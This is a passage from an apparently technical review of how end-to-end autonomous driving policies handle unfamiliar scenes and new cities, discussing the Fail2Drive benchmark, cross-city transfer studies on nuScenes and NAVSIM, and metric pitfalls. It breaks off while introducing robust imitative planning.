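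Researchers still use interPlan, and *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) reports results on a version with 335 scenes. According to *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), users specify an altered scene as a nuPlan scene plus a list of changes. A tester could therefore score a policy in the same way on the original and altered scenes and compare the scores.

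### The design of Fail2Drive

Fail2Drive, which Gerstenecker and colleagues published in April 2026, is built on this comparison. Its 200 CARLA routes, on average 219 metres long, form 100 pairs. Both routes in a pair follow the same road to the same goal in the same traffic. The familiar route contains a standard CARLA scene or, for some types of change, an ordinary stretch of road, and the altered route contains one deliberate change. Since a route is too short for more than one event, it is usually clear what caused a failure.

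The changes fall into 17 new scenario classes in four categories. Three classes test lateral avoidance, or whether a policy steers around an obstacle of unfamiliar shape or position. Five test longitudinal control, or whether it slows down or stops for something that looks unfamiliar, such as a braking car whose brake lights don't work. Four require behaviour rare in CARLA's training data, such as waiting at a blocked road. The other five add objects that a driver should ignore, such as a picture of a child on an advertisement.

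Fail2Drive prohibits training on its routes, scenario definitions or objects, but allows models pretrained on internet images and text. The pretraining data may include many photographs of hay bales, for example, even if the model has never been trained to stop for one.

A benchmark of unfamiliar scenes could accidentally include impossible ones. To check for this, Gerstenecker and colleagues added rules for the new scenes to PDMLite, a rule-based expert that reads exact positions from the simulator. Any route the extended expert completes is solvable.

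### Driving score, success rate and two ways to state a loss

Fail2Drive uses CARLA's driving score. Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, write it as

$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{RC}_i \prod_j p_{i,j},$$

where $\mathrm{RC}_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completes and each infraction $j$ multiplies the result by a penalty factor $p_{i,j}$ of at most 1. Suppose that the factor for a collision is 0.6. A car that hits an obstacle, carries on and reaches the end then scores 60 for that route.

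The success rate (SR) is the percentage of routes that the car finishes in time without any infraction, so the same drive counts as a failure. Fail2Drive also combines the two scores in their harmonic mean,

$$\mathrm{HM} = \frac{2\cdot \mathrm{DS}\cdot \mathrm{SR}}{\mathrm{DS}+\mathrm{SR}},$$

which lies closer to the lower of the two and is zero if either is zero. A harmonic mean of zero can therefore hide a respectable driving score.

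SimLingo, which drives with one front camera and builds on a pretrained vision-language model, completed 79.3% of the familiar routes and 55.0% of the altered ones. This is an absolute loss of 24.3 percentage points and a relative loss of 30.6% (24.3 divided by 79.3). Its driving score fell by only 13.2%, from 82.6 to 71.7, because the score still counts the distance a car covers when it breaks a rule.

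The absolute loss is the number of extra failures to expect per 100 altered routes, about 24 for SimLingo. The relative loss is the share of its original success rate that a model lost. Two models can have similar values on one measure and very different values on the other. TCP, an older camera model, and HiP-AD, a newer one with six cameras, both lost just under 20% of their original success rate, which was a drop of 7.7 percentage points for TCP and 14.0 for HiP-AD.

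### Results for seven learned models

Gerstenecker and colleagues ran every model with three random seeds and averaged the results. The success rates were:

| Model | Input | Familiar routes | Altered routes | Loss in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | one camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 7.7 | 19.7% |
| UniAD | six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 8.7 | 24.0% |
| Orion | six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 6.0 | 11.5% |
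| HiP-AD | six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 14.0 | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | one camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 24.3 | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 17.4 | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | exact object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 27.0 | 31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | exact simulator data | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.7 | 1.8% |

The success rates of the seven learned models fell by an average of 15 percentage points, a relative drop of 22.8%. PlanT 2.0 did best of the seven on the familiar routes but lost the most. It receives exact object positions, so perception errors cannot explain its failures.

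Ling and colleagues list results for some stronger models. On the altered routes, BridgeDrive's success rate fell from 95.0% to 75.0%, TFv6's from 93.3% to 70.7%, and BevAD's from 83.3% to 68.7%. All three completed more of the altered routes than any of the original seven models, but their relative losses, between 17.6% and 24.3%, are close to the earlier average. Better general driving has raised success rates on both sets of routes but has done little to reduce the proportion lost.

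Gerstenecker and colleagues base their results by category on the four models that scored above 70 on the familiar routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. The table gives the average of the four models' harmonic means. The scores for familiar routes are calculated from the paper's scores for altered routes and its relative losses.

| Category | Familiar routes | Altered routes | Mean relative loss |
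|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rare in training | 86 | 39 | 53.6% |
| Lateral avoidance | 62 | 41 | 33.6% |
| Longitudinal control | 82 | 76 | 7.2% |
| Irrelevant objects | 91 | 86 | 4.4% |

The models did about equally badly on altered routes that required rare behaviour and on those that required lateral avoidance, so the losses differ because the familiar routes differ. In three of the four behaviour classes (blocked roads, walls and pedestrians walking in the lane), the familiar route has no special event, and a policy only has to follow the road. The 53.6% loss therefore reflects the difficulty of handling any obstacle as well as the obstacle's unfamiliarity. In the lateral classes, the familiar route already has a standard CARLA obstacle to drive around, so the 33.6% loss better isolates the effect of unfamiliarity.

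The small loss in longitudinal control is encouraging. These models had learned to slow down for a range of things ahead of them, including some that were not in their training data.

### Blocked roads, missing cones and a printed road

On some routes, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road, and the car has to wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes them. PlanT 2.0's harmonic mean fell by 69.5% on these routes, although it was given every obstacle's position. TransFuser++'s fell by only 26.7%, but it also had failures that better vision would not have prevented. In one case, it correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road and still planned to drive at full speed.

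In another class, a wall blocks the road, and in four out of five cases it carries a full-size picture of a road. The strong models all fell from a harmonic mean of around 100 to zero, meaning that none of them finished any of these routes without an infraction. In one example, SimLingo planned a path along the printed road and identified a car in the picture. The picture can't fully explain the failures, because TransFuser++ has a lidar, which measures the distance to a wall whatever is printed on it, and PlanT 2.0 receives no images. Both models seem to have lacked the behaviour of stopping for something that fills the road.

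The models depended on different cues at roadworks. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones but left the large warning sign, PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to zero. This confirms in closed-loop driving the reliance on cones that its planned paths had already suggested in edited scenes. TransFuser++ relied on the main warning sign and fell from 33 to zero without it, while SimLingo fell from 76 to 56.

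These zeros are based on few drives. The 100 pairs are spread over 17 classes, which is about six per class, and a particular variant of the roadworks has even fewer.

Unfamiliar obstacles in the lane were hard for every strong model, even when the obstacles were large and clearly visible in both camera images and lidar data. TransFuser++ had the highest harmonic mean on these routes, at 23, and the other three models scored between 11 and 12. Many of the obstacles come from the same collection of 3D objects as CARLA's standard ones, so an odd visual style probably doesn't explain the low scores. When cars were parked at unusual angles, HiP-AD and TransFuser++ often detected them but predicted CARLA's default angle, though they sometimes still got past.

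SimLingo collided on 87% of the routes where pedestrians walked along the lane. It often slowed down, but its written commentary described a nonexistent car or cyclist, and it followed the pedestrians too closely and hit them when they paused. It had evidently learned something about following slower traffic, but did not apply it to pedestrians.

When animals replaced pedestrians, HiP-AD and TransFuser++ reacted more reliably to deer and zebras, which have long, visible legs, than to pigs and crocodiles. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 collided more often when an ordinary car ignored the right of way than when an emergency vehicle did, presumably because only emergency vehicles had done this in training.

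An infraction count can also mislead about the kind of error a policy makes. After Gerstenecker and colleagues covered parts of the stop signs, SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of routes. SimLingo still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA counts as an infraction.

Irrelevant objects had little effect on performance overall, except for PlanT 2.0, which lost 13.7%. In one scene, it swerved widely around a mailbox that was not in its way. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 also drove about 10% slower on routes with these objects.

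### Solvable scenes, familiar towns and low baselines

The extended expert's driving score and harmonic mean each fell by 1.7% on the altered routes. Since it succeeded in 95.3% of drives, impossible scenes can explain only a small part of the learned models' failures. But its small loss is not evidence that rule-based driving generalises, because Gerstenecker and colleagues had written rules for these scenes, whereas the learned models had not been trained on them. The expert also receives the simulator's data directly, so its results don't show whether a single camera provides enough information to tell a printed road from a real one.

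An expert's failure is weaker evidence than its success. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) used the same expert in scenes where a vending machine stuck out into the lane. The expert hit the machine in every run, although the measured gap was wide enough to pass each time. A tester who relied on the expert alone would have discarded all of these scenes as impossible. The paper instead measures the free width and counts a corridor as passable if it is at least 2.30 metres wide, which is the car's width of 1.84 metres plus a margin. That limit is also a convention, as PlanT 2.0 drove through a 2.07-metre corridor three times without touching anything.

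Fail2Drive also found that the driving score can rank a policy that crashes above one that stops correctly. In a corridor between two parked cars that was too narrow to pass, SimLingo hit the cars in all 12 runs and averaged 52.2. TransFuser++ stopped correctly in all 12 and averaged 40.6, and the expert, which also always stopped, averaged 37.8. SimLingo scored higher because the extra distance it covered outweighed its collision penalties. Fail2Drive reduces this problem by clearing blocked roads after a minute, so that a car that waits can still finish, and by reporting the success rate, which counts any drive with a collision as a failure.

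All of Fail2Drive's routes are in Town 13, a large map that CARLA reserves for validation. At least one of the seven models, PlanT 2.0, was trained on data from this town, and a version trained without that data scored less than half as much there. TransFuser++ was probably trained on Town 13 too, because in the PlanT 2.0 paper Gerstenecker and colleagues list a separate version of it trained without the town.

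Pairing removes part of this problem, since a model trained in the town has the same advantage on both routes of a pair. But the measured losses still may not apply to a new town. A model that drives poorly on the new roads will complete fewer familiar routes, so its score has less room to fall when a strange obstacle appears, and its relative loss could be larger or smaller. For PlanT 2.0, Fail2Drive therefore measures the effect of new objects and events in a familiar place, whereas a policy deployed in a new city faces new objects and new roads together.

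Relative losses are unreliable for weak models. TCP's driving score fell from 24.7 to 24.5, a loss of only 0.8%, which is the smallest of any model even though TCP drives badly. In lateral avoidance, UniAD's harmonic mean rose by 84% on the altered routes, from about 7 to 13, an increase that a few lucky drives could produce. Orion's rose by 48%, from about 23 to 34. Stranger obstacles probably didn't make either model better at avoiding them. This is a good reason to leave weak models out of the category averages, as Gerstenecker and colleagues do, and to print the original scores next to every percentage.

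### From the simulator to the road

Some researchers avoid CARLA. *LaWanle* (2026), which examines why leading driving models fail at simple turns, omits CARLA benchmarks on the grounds that game-engine images and a few scripted scenes let a policy overfit to the simulator. Fail2Drive adds scenes, but its images still come from a game engine. Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads.

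Calling success in CARLA "necessary" for driving well on real roads seems too strong as a general claim. A policy trained on real camera images might fail in CARLA because the images look artificial, yet do well on an actual road. The claim is much stronger for models trained in CARLA, since there is little reason to expect a model that hasn't learned to stop for a blocked road there to do so elsewhere.

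There is some evidence that failures of this type occur outside CARLA. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. The study used Fail2Drive's tools to build CARLA scenes with a stationary obstacle in the lane and matching scenes without it. In the scenes with an obstacle, 58.1% of the model's planned paths ran into it, even though a simple decoder could detect the obstacle almost perfectly from the model's internal image data.

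Cercola and colleagues then let the model drive in 24 simulated scenes reconstructed from real recordings. When they inserted a stopped car 40 metres ahead, the rate of front collisions rose from about one in four drives to about four in five, an increase of 54.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 33.3 to 75.0). Because the inserted car might have looked unnatural, they repeated the test with cars that were already in the recordings. The model hit the car ahead in 16 of 38 scenes when that car stopped and in none when it kept moving.

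For this model, at least, the failure was not limited to CARLA's graphics. But the reconstructed scenes are still simulations, and the study covers only one model and one kind of hazard. Like Fail2Drive's blocked roads, its pairs also compare a road with an obstacle to one without, so they don't show how much of the increase comes from unfamiliarity.

### Choosing scenes, averages and shifts

Pairs are worth the effort when the tester can add or remove the new feature without changing the place. They rule out differences in road and traffic as explanations, and they usually need fewer drives. Take SimLingo's success rates and assume one drive per route. With 100 familiar and 100 altered routes that have nothing to do with each other, the standard error of the difference is

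$$\sqrt{\frac{0.793\times 0.207 + 0.550\times 0.450}{100}} \approx 0.064,$$

or 6.4 points. Now suppose that the routes form pairs and that SimLingo never completes an altered route after failing its familiar partner. The difference within a pair is then 1 in 24.3% of pairs and 0 in the rest, and the standard error falls to

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.243\times 0.757}{100}} \approx 0.043.$$

This is the best case. An unpaired test would need more than twice as many routes to match it, and pairing would not improve precision if the paired results were unrelated. The number of scenes a test needs also matters when checking a fine-tuned policy.

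Paired scenes do not work for new road layouts, because replacing a crossroads with a roundabout also changes other parts of the scene. Fail2Drive has unusual arrangements of obstacles but no new types of road. Tests of new layouts, such as CARNOVEL, a set of unfamiliar CARLA scenes by Filos and colleagues, have to compare different places. The tester should match traffic density and route length as closely as possible, and report how well a capable expert does on both sets.

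If the new feature comes in degrees, a tester can vary it step by step instead of comparing two versions. Bulat and colleagues narrowed the corridor between the parked cars in 12 steps and recorded the width at which each model stopped trying to pass. TFv6 had a clear limit, whereas BridgeDrive attempted every width, including a corridor that was completely closed. In Ling and colleagues' list, BridgeDrive has the highest success rate of the learned models on Fail2Drive's altered routes, but that average does not reveal this behaviour. Testing in steps requires more driving, since 12 widths with three versions of the traffic make 36 drives per model for one type of scene.

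The way a tester averages the results matters when a policy drives several cars in a scene. If $k_i$ of the $n_i$ cars in scene $i$ succeed, and there are $N$ scenes, the scene-based and vehicle-based averages are

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{k_i}{n_i} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sum_i k_i}{\sum_i n_i}.$$

If both of two cars reach their goals in one scene and 40 of 50 do in another, the success rate is 90% averaged over scenes and 81% averaged over vehicles. Crowded scenes dominate the average over vehicles, while the average over scenes can count one car on an empty road as much as 50 cars at a busy junction. In Fail2Drive the policy drives one car per route, so the two averages are the same, but they can differ in a self-play simulator.

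Both averages can also hide the effect of a new object. If an obstacle stands in the path of one car out of 20 and that car always hits it, overall success falls by only 5 percentage points. To measure how the policy handles the obstacle, a tester should separately score the cars that encounter it.

The choice of shifts may affect the overall figure more than any of this. The four strongest models lost 4.4% in scenes with irrelevant objects and 53.6% in scenes that required rare behaviour. If nine out of ten altered scenes had irrelevant objects and the rest required rare behaviour, the weighted average loss would be about 9%. If the proportions were reversed, the same models would lose about 49%. Fail2Drive's 22.8% reflects its own mix of scenes, and nothing suggests that any city has the same mix.

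When preparing a policy for a particular place, it makes sense to weight each type of scene by how often it occurs there and to report rare but dangerous types separately. The test should also include scenes with irrelevant objects, such as mailboxes, even if they cause few failures. Without them, a policy that stops for every unfamiliar object would look cautious on the blocked roads, and the test would not show that it also stops when it has no need to.

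## Measuring the loss in a new city

Researchers can use paired routes to isolate the effect of an unfamiliar obstacle, but they can't build a pair in which only the city differs. They have to compare average scores between cities instead, so the measured loss depends heavily on which scores they compare.

### Keeping the cities apart

The usual nuScenes split has 700 training scenes and 150 validation scenes, and both sets include scenes from Boston and Singapore. Any policy tested this way has already trained on recordings from both cities, so its score doesn't measure how well it would drive in a new city.

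In *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026) split the same data by city. They train one policy on Boston's 390 training scenes (2.12 hours of driving) and another on Singapore's 310 (1.68 hours). They then test each policy's planning on the validation scenes of both cities, about 0.4 hours per city, with no further training.

The planner, LAW, works from camera images. Its backbone, the part of the network that turns images into features, is normally a Swin Transformer with supervised pretraining on ImageNet, which means that it first learned to name the objects in labelled photographs. The test is open-loop. Path error is the distance between planned and recorded positions, averaged over one, two and three seconds ahead, and the collision rate is the percentage of plans that would hit something. The March 2026 version of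 the paper gives these results for the Swin backbone:

| Training city | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.60 m, 0.32% | 5.86 m, 6.19% |
| Singapore | 1.11 m, 0.62% | 0.87 m, 0.58% |

When the same planner was trained on both cities, its path error on the mixed validation set was 0.69 m. This is slightly lower than the average for the two local policies, which is about 0.73 m when weighted by the number of scenes. The mixed benchmark therefore gives no indication of an error as large as 5.86 m.

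Naeinian and colleagues attribute the large loss from Boston to Singapore partly to the change from right-hand to left-hand traffic. The size of the early error suggests another cause as well. The Boston policy's plans were off by 3.55 m after one second, 5.88 m after two and 8.14 m after three. A lane is about 3.5 m wide, and no car moves a full lane sideways in one second, so a plan to cross to the wrong side of the road would be unlikely to produce such a large error so early. A wrong speed could produce it, for example if the policy planned to keep driving where the human driver had stopped. Measuring the error along the road and across it separately would help to settle this. The study also does not separate the effect of the city from that of weather, light or season.

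### The error ratio

Naeinian and colleagues summarise transfer by dividing a policy's error in the new city by its error at home. If $E(A \to B)$ is the error of a policy trained in city $A$ and tested in city $B$, the error ratio is

$$\rho(A \to B) = \frac{E(A \to B)}{E(A \to A)}.$$

For the Swin backbone, the ratio is 9.8 (5.86/0.60) from Boston to Singapore and 1.3 (1.11/0.87) from Singapore to Boston. The ratios for collisions are 19.3 and 1.1.

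A ratio near 1 can mean that a policy drives badly in both cities rather than that it transfers well. With a frozen DINOv2 backbone (one that stays fixed while the rest of the planner trains), the Singapore policy had a path error of 3.70 m at home and 3.81 m in Boston. Its ratio of 1.03 is better than Swin's 1.28, although Swin's error in Boston was less than a third as large. The generalisation gap can also look good for a policy that drives badly in both cities.

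The ratio also compares two test cities that may not be equally hard. Singapore's validation scenes gave even the locally trained Swin policy an error of 0.87 m, against 0.60 m for the local policy in Boston. To keep the test city fixed, one can divide by the error of the policy trained there:

$$\rho'(A \to B) = \frac{E(A \to B)}{E(B \to B)}.$$

This gives 5.86/0.87, or 6.7, for the Boston policy in Singapore, and 1.11/0.60, or 1.85, for the Singapore policy in Boston. The Boston policy still loses much more, but the ratio between the two falls from 7.6 to 3.6, so about half of the apparent asymmetry came from comparing different test cities.

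Whichever reference one uses, the product of the two directions is the same, because both products equal

$$\frac{E(A \to B)\,E(B \to A)}{E(A \to A)\,E(B \to B)}.$$

Here it is about 12.5. Its square root is about 3.5, which means that moving between these cities multiplied the path error by about 3.5 on average. The difficulty of the two test sets cancels out of this figure.

The Singapore policy, which serves as the local reference, trained on about a fifth less driving than the Boston policy, and a local policy with more data would probably have set a stricter standard. Someone preparing to enter a new city may also lack the recordings to train a local policy. Readers can calculate either ratio from the four errors in the table, which they could not do from a published ratio alone.

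### What self-supervised pretraining improved

Naeinian and colleagues mainly tested whether a different backbone reduces the loss. They put self-supervised backbones, which are pretrained on images without labels, into LAW. Some were pretrained on general photographs and others on nuScenes. Of the pretraining methods, I-JEPA trains a backbone to predict the features of hidden parts of an image from the visible parts, MAE to fill in the hidden pixels, and DINOv2 to give similar features to different views of one image.

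Pretraining on general photographs helped little. An I-JEPA backbone fine-tuned in Boston matched Swin there, with a path error of 0.59 m, but its error in Singapore was 3.61 m, or 6.1 times as high. When the backbone was trained in Singapore instead, its error rose from 0.73 m there to 5.60 m in Boston, or 7.7 times as high. Swin had lost more going from Boston to Singapore than in the other direction, so that asymmetry does not hold for every backbone.

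A frozen version of the same backbone had nearly the same path error in Singapore as Swin, 5.87 m, but its collision rate was 1.76%, compared with 6.19% for Swin. Planners with nearly equal path errors can therefore have collision rates that differ by more than a factor of three.

The best results came from I-JEPA backbones pretrained on nuScenes, but they depended on the shape of the input images:

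| Backbone | Boston to Singapore | Singapore to Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Swin, supervised | 5.86 m, 6.19% | 1.11 m, 0.62% |
| I-JEPA, rectangular images, frozen | 0.95 m, 0.49% | 3.50 m, 6.53% |
| I-JEPA, square images, frozen | 4.05 m, 4.49% | 0.64 m, 0.45% |

The version with rectangular images almost eliminated the loss in Singapore and failed in Boston, while the version with square images did the reverse. Image shape has no obvious reason to have opposite effects in the two cities. When the two versions trained on both cities, their errors were 0.61 m and 0.65 m, so the mixed benchmark did not reveal this difference. Each result comes from a single training run, and a second run might not show the same pattern.

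All twelve nuScenes-pretrained variants of I-JEPA, DINOv2 and MAE had a lower path error than Swin in the transfer from Boston to Singapore, but ten of them still had errors between 3.5 and 4.1 m. In the transfer from Singapore to Boston, only two of the twelve had a lower error than Swin.

The result may also not be strictly zero-shot, because the backbone may have seen the target city during pretraining. Naeinian and colleagues describe the pretraining data as nuScenes, which covers both cities. Unless the pretraining excluded the target city, the backbone had already trained on images of its streets, though without labels or driving examples. The result would still be useful, because unlabelled video is cheap to collect.

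The rectangular I-JEPA version has an error of 0.95 m in Singapore. The paper reports this as 1.20 times the error in its home city, which implies a home error of 0.79 m. The supplementary table instead gives a home error of 1.38 m, which would make the ratio 0.69. In the same table, several other backbones have identical results in both cities, to the last digit at every time horizon, so a copying error seems likely. The error measured in Singapore is more informative than either ratio.

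A revised abstract of *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, dated June 2026, omits the ratios and says only that some self-supervised methods pretrained on driving data can substantially reduce the loss. This wording fits the results better than the summary on the lead author's website, where Naeinian and colleagues say that such backbones "consistently improve" robustness across cities. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) already cites the study as evidence for a broad version of the claim, that self-supervised features improve end-to-end driving.

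### Four cities in NAVSIM

The second half of the study uses NAVSIM, with recordings from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. NAVSIM scores each planned path separately, so errors can't build up over repeated decisions, although Naeinian and colleagues call the test closed-loop. The score, PDMS (Predictive Driver Model Score), runs from 0 to 100.

With TransFuser, a planner that uses cameras and lidar, and a supervised ResNet34 backbone, the scores were:

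| Training city (hours of data) | Las Vegas | Boston | Pittsburgh | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas (72.7) | 89.2 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 45.3 |
| Boston (12.1) | 75.3 | 73.3 | 53.6 | 41.5 |
| Pittsburgh (9.7) | 68.8 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 43.0 |
| Singapore (5.8) | 57.9 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 41.0 |
| All four (100.3) | 88.4 | 81.4 | 75.7 | 59.9 |

The policy trained in Boston scored higher in Las Vegas than in Boston, and the policy trained in Singapore scored lower there than in any other city. Las Vegas is evidently the easiest test set and Singapore the hardest, so comparing a policy's score in its training city with its score elsewhere is a poor measure of transfer.

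Each column compares policies in the same test city. In Singapore, the NAVSIM policy trained in Boston scored 41.5 and the one trained locally scored 41.0, so moving from Boston to Singapore caused no loss relative to a local policy. In nuScenes, which used a different planner, the path error after the same move was 6.7 times that of a local policy.

Left-hand traffic may still hurt performance. The local policy was trained on only 5.8 hours of data and may have been too weak to be a useful reference. With one fine-tuned MAE backbone, the local policy scored 58.2 in Singapore and the Boston policy scored 43.8. Singapore's test set also has only 13 scenes, so differences of a few points are unreliable.

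Naeinian and colleagues rank the ResNet34 policies by their average score in the cities they were not trained in, and the Boston policy comes first with 56.8. But its average includes easy Las Vegas scenes, which are excluded from the Las Vegas policy's average. In Pittsburgh and Singapore, which are new to both policies, the Las Vegas policy did better, averaging 50.2 against 47.6.

The policy trained on all four cities scored 23 points higher than the local policy in Pittsburgh and 19 points higher in Singapore. The amount of data is unlikely to be the whole reason, since Las Vegas supplied almost three quarters of the hours and the policy trained only there scored just 55.1 in Pittsburgh. Local recordings and recordings from elsewhere seem to complement each other, even when traffic drives on different sides of the road. Adding recordings from the other cities did not improve the score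 in Las Vegas, which already had plenty of data.

Self-supervised backbones made less difference in NAVSIM than in nuScenes, and the effect depended on the sensors. Naeinian and colleagues single out a frozen MAE backbone, pretrained on square nuScenes images, as the most consistent across cities in Latent TransFuser, a version of the planner without lidar. The next table compares it with ResNet34, using the average score in the three cities where each policy did not train, calculated from the paper's results:

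| Training city | With lidar: ResNet34 | With lidar: MAE | Cameras only: ResNet34 | Cameras only: MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 56.8 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 59.2 |
| Las Vegas | 55.8 | 56.9 | 52.1 | 55.0 |
| Pittsburgh | 55.7 | 56.6 | 56.8 | 61.3 |
| Singapore | 48.9 | 33.8 | 48.1 | 51.5 |

Without lidar, MAE raised the score by between 3 and 5 points for every training city. With lidar, it raised the score by about a point in two cases, but lowered it by almost 3 points when the policy trained in Boston and by 15 when it trained in Singapore. Better image features may matter less when lidar already supplies the shape of the scene, but that would not explain a 15-point drop. The drop may be one of the large swings that can result from training on one small city and testing a single run.

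### A smaller loss with another planner

Another group moved a planner from Boston to Singapore with much less damage. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, mainly study how to adjust a planner while it drives. For one experiment, they trained a planner called SparseDrive only on nuScenes data from Boston and tested it in three districts of Singapore. Before any adjustment, the results were:

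| Place | Path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.45% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.10% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 0.51% |

SparseDrive and LAW had almost the same path error in the city where they were trained. In Singapore, SparseDrive's error roughly doubled, while LAW's rose nearly tenfold. Results also differ among the three Singapore districts, especially for collisions, so the city's average depends on which streets the test includes.

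The increase in collision rate in percentage points is a safer comparison than the ratio of the rates, which would suggest the opposite conclusion. The increase was 0.50 points for SparseDrive in Holland Village and 5.87 for LAW. The ratio is 51 for SparseDrive (0.51/0.01) and 19 for LAW, although SparseDrive's collision rate in the new city was about one twelfth of LAW's. SparseDrive's ratio is unreliable because its denominator is so small. Boston's usual validation scenes contain about 3,000 planning moments, so if Fang and colleagues used those, a rate of 0.01% averaged over three time horizons corresponds to about one collision at one horizon, and one more would halve the ratio.

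Several differences between the planners could explain the disagreement. One is how well they use data about the car's position and orientation over time. SparseDrive receives such data, as Fang and colleagues note when they test it with faulty localisation. In an open-loop test, the data could keep its plans fairly close to the recorded path even if it recognised little in the new street. If LAW used such data less effectively, that could explain its large error after only one second.

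SparseDrive also plans differently. It first chooses among groups of typical paths and then corrects the chosen path. *RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the same method in work on moving planners between cities. Starting from a path that resembles human driving should limit how far a plan can go wrong in an unfamiliar place.

Training length also differed. SparseDrive went through its training data 100 times in one stage and 10 times in another, while LAW went through its data only 12 times. The effect of this difference in a new city is unclear, because longer training can improve a policy but can also make it more dependent on the city it was trained on. The two planners had almost equal errors in Boston, where both were trained, which gives no sign that LAW had trained too little but doesn't rule it out.

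Even the close match in Boston may be partly accidental, since papers calculate path error in different ways. One of Fang and colleagues' tables lists SparseDrive's error as 1.13 m on clear images, while another lists it as 0.63 m in thick artificial fog. The tables use different scoring conventions, which seem to change the figure more than the fog does. Comparing each planner with itself avoids most of this problem, but it still affects comparisons in metres between the two papers.

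No published comparison changes these factors one at a time. Training both planners several times on the same Boston scenes, with and without motion data, and scoring them with the same code would show which factors matter. Until someone does this, the tenfold increase in error from Boston to Singapore is a result for one trained planner, and a twofold increase is equally well supported.

Fang and colleagues also tested the Boston-trained SparseDrive on Singapore scenes with close interactions between road users, which make up less than 5% of the test data there. Its path error was 0.84 m, lower than in any of the three districts, but its collision rate was 1.15%, higher than in all of them. Path error alone would therefore make these scenes look easier. However, the numbers are small, so the collision rates may be unreliable. The rate fell to 0.51% when the researchers added artificial fog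 to the images, and fog is unlikely to have made the planner safer.

### From Singapore to Boston, and between datasets

*CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests transfer in the other direction. Its benchmark, CityTransfer-Bench, trains models on all of nuScenes' Singapore scenes, 12,435 of the dataset's 28,130 training samples, and tests them in Boston. It covers object detection and road segmentation as well as planning, so it can show which of these tasks lose performance in the new city.

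CityGen generates camera images in the style of the target city, which it learns from unlabelled videos. Each image keeps the lane geometry and the positions of road users from a driving sample. The planner, UniAD, trains first on these images and then on real Singapore data. The test is not purely zero-shot, because images of Boston influence the training, but it needs no labels from Boston.

With CityGen's images, UniAD had a path error of 0.984 m and a collision rate of 0.350% in Boston. When Qian and colleagues described Singapore's style to the generator instead of Boston's, the error was 1.169 m. Both errors are close to the 1.11 m that Naeinian and colleagues measured for LAW with the Swin backbone in the same direction, so both planners lose a moderate amount of performance from this move in open-loop tests.

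Detection was far worse. A detector trained only on Singapore scored 10.18 out of 100 in Boston on a standard measure of precision, and CityGen's images raised this to 13.06. The planner is a separate model, but its path error of about a metre, when detection was this poor, is another reason to suspect that open-loop planning scores depend only weakly on what a system recognises in its images.

Qian and colleagues report that planning improved less than detection and segmentation. A plausible reason is that the generator changes a scene's appearance but preserves its layout so that the existing labels remain valid. It can make a Singapore street look like Boston, but a car that kept left in the recording still keeps left in the new images. The generated images can therefore reduce errors caused by unfamiliar buildings and light, but not those caused by driving on the other side of the road.

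Research on trajectory prediction, which forecasts where other road users will go, found a similar loss earlier. UniTraj (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) converts several driving datasets, including nuScenes and Waymo's, to a common format. Prediction models lost a lot of accuracy on datasets they had not trained on, and training on larger and more varied data helped. These results don't isolate the effect of a new city, because datasets also differ in how their makers selected scenes, tracked vehicles and drew maps.

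### Company claims of zero-shot driving

Companies make broader claims about new places than these studies do. Wayve, a British developer of driving software, took its system on a tour of 500 cities. That is far more variety than two or four cities in a dataset, and real driving is a closed-loop test. But the number of cities does not measure the loss in performance. To estimate that, a reader would need to know the distance driven in each city, how often the safety driver took over, and the takeover rate in the places whose data trained the system. The reader would also need to know whether the system had trained on local recordings before the visit and which routes it drove, since an hour on main roads in good weather may include few of the junctions that make a city difficult.

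Waabi, a Canadian developer of self-driving trucks, makes a "zero-shot" claim that is mainly about driving a new truck without further training. A different truck changes where the sensors sit, how much room the vehicle needs to turn and how it responds to braking and steering. Handling these changes would be an achievement, but if the roads stay the same, it would provide little evidence of how well the policy would drive in an unfamiliar city.

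## Detecting unfamiliar scenes and adapting while driving

A car that meets an unfamiliar scene has only seconds to respond, which is too little time to retrain its driving policy. In 2020, Filos and colleagues divided this problem into three questions: can a policy identify a scene unlike its training data, can it still find a safe plan there, and can it learn from the experience? Newer planners have surpassed the driving scores in their paper, but researchers are still working on the questions.

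### Robust imitative planning

Filos and colleagues propose robust imitative planning (RIP), which uses an ensemble of imitation models. The models share a design, but each starts from different random parameters and trains on its own random resample of the recordings. For an observation $x$ and a candidate path $y$, model $k$ computes $\log q(y \mid x;\theta_k)$, the log-probability that the expert would drive that path.

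In a familiar scene the models give similar scores, because their training data covered such scenes. In an unfamiliar scene nothing in the data ties their scores together, and they tend to diverge. RIP measures the divergence by the variance across models:

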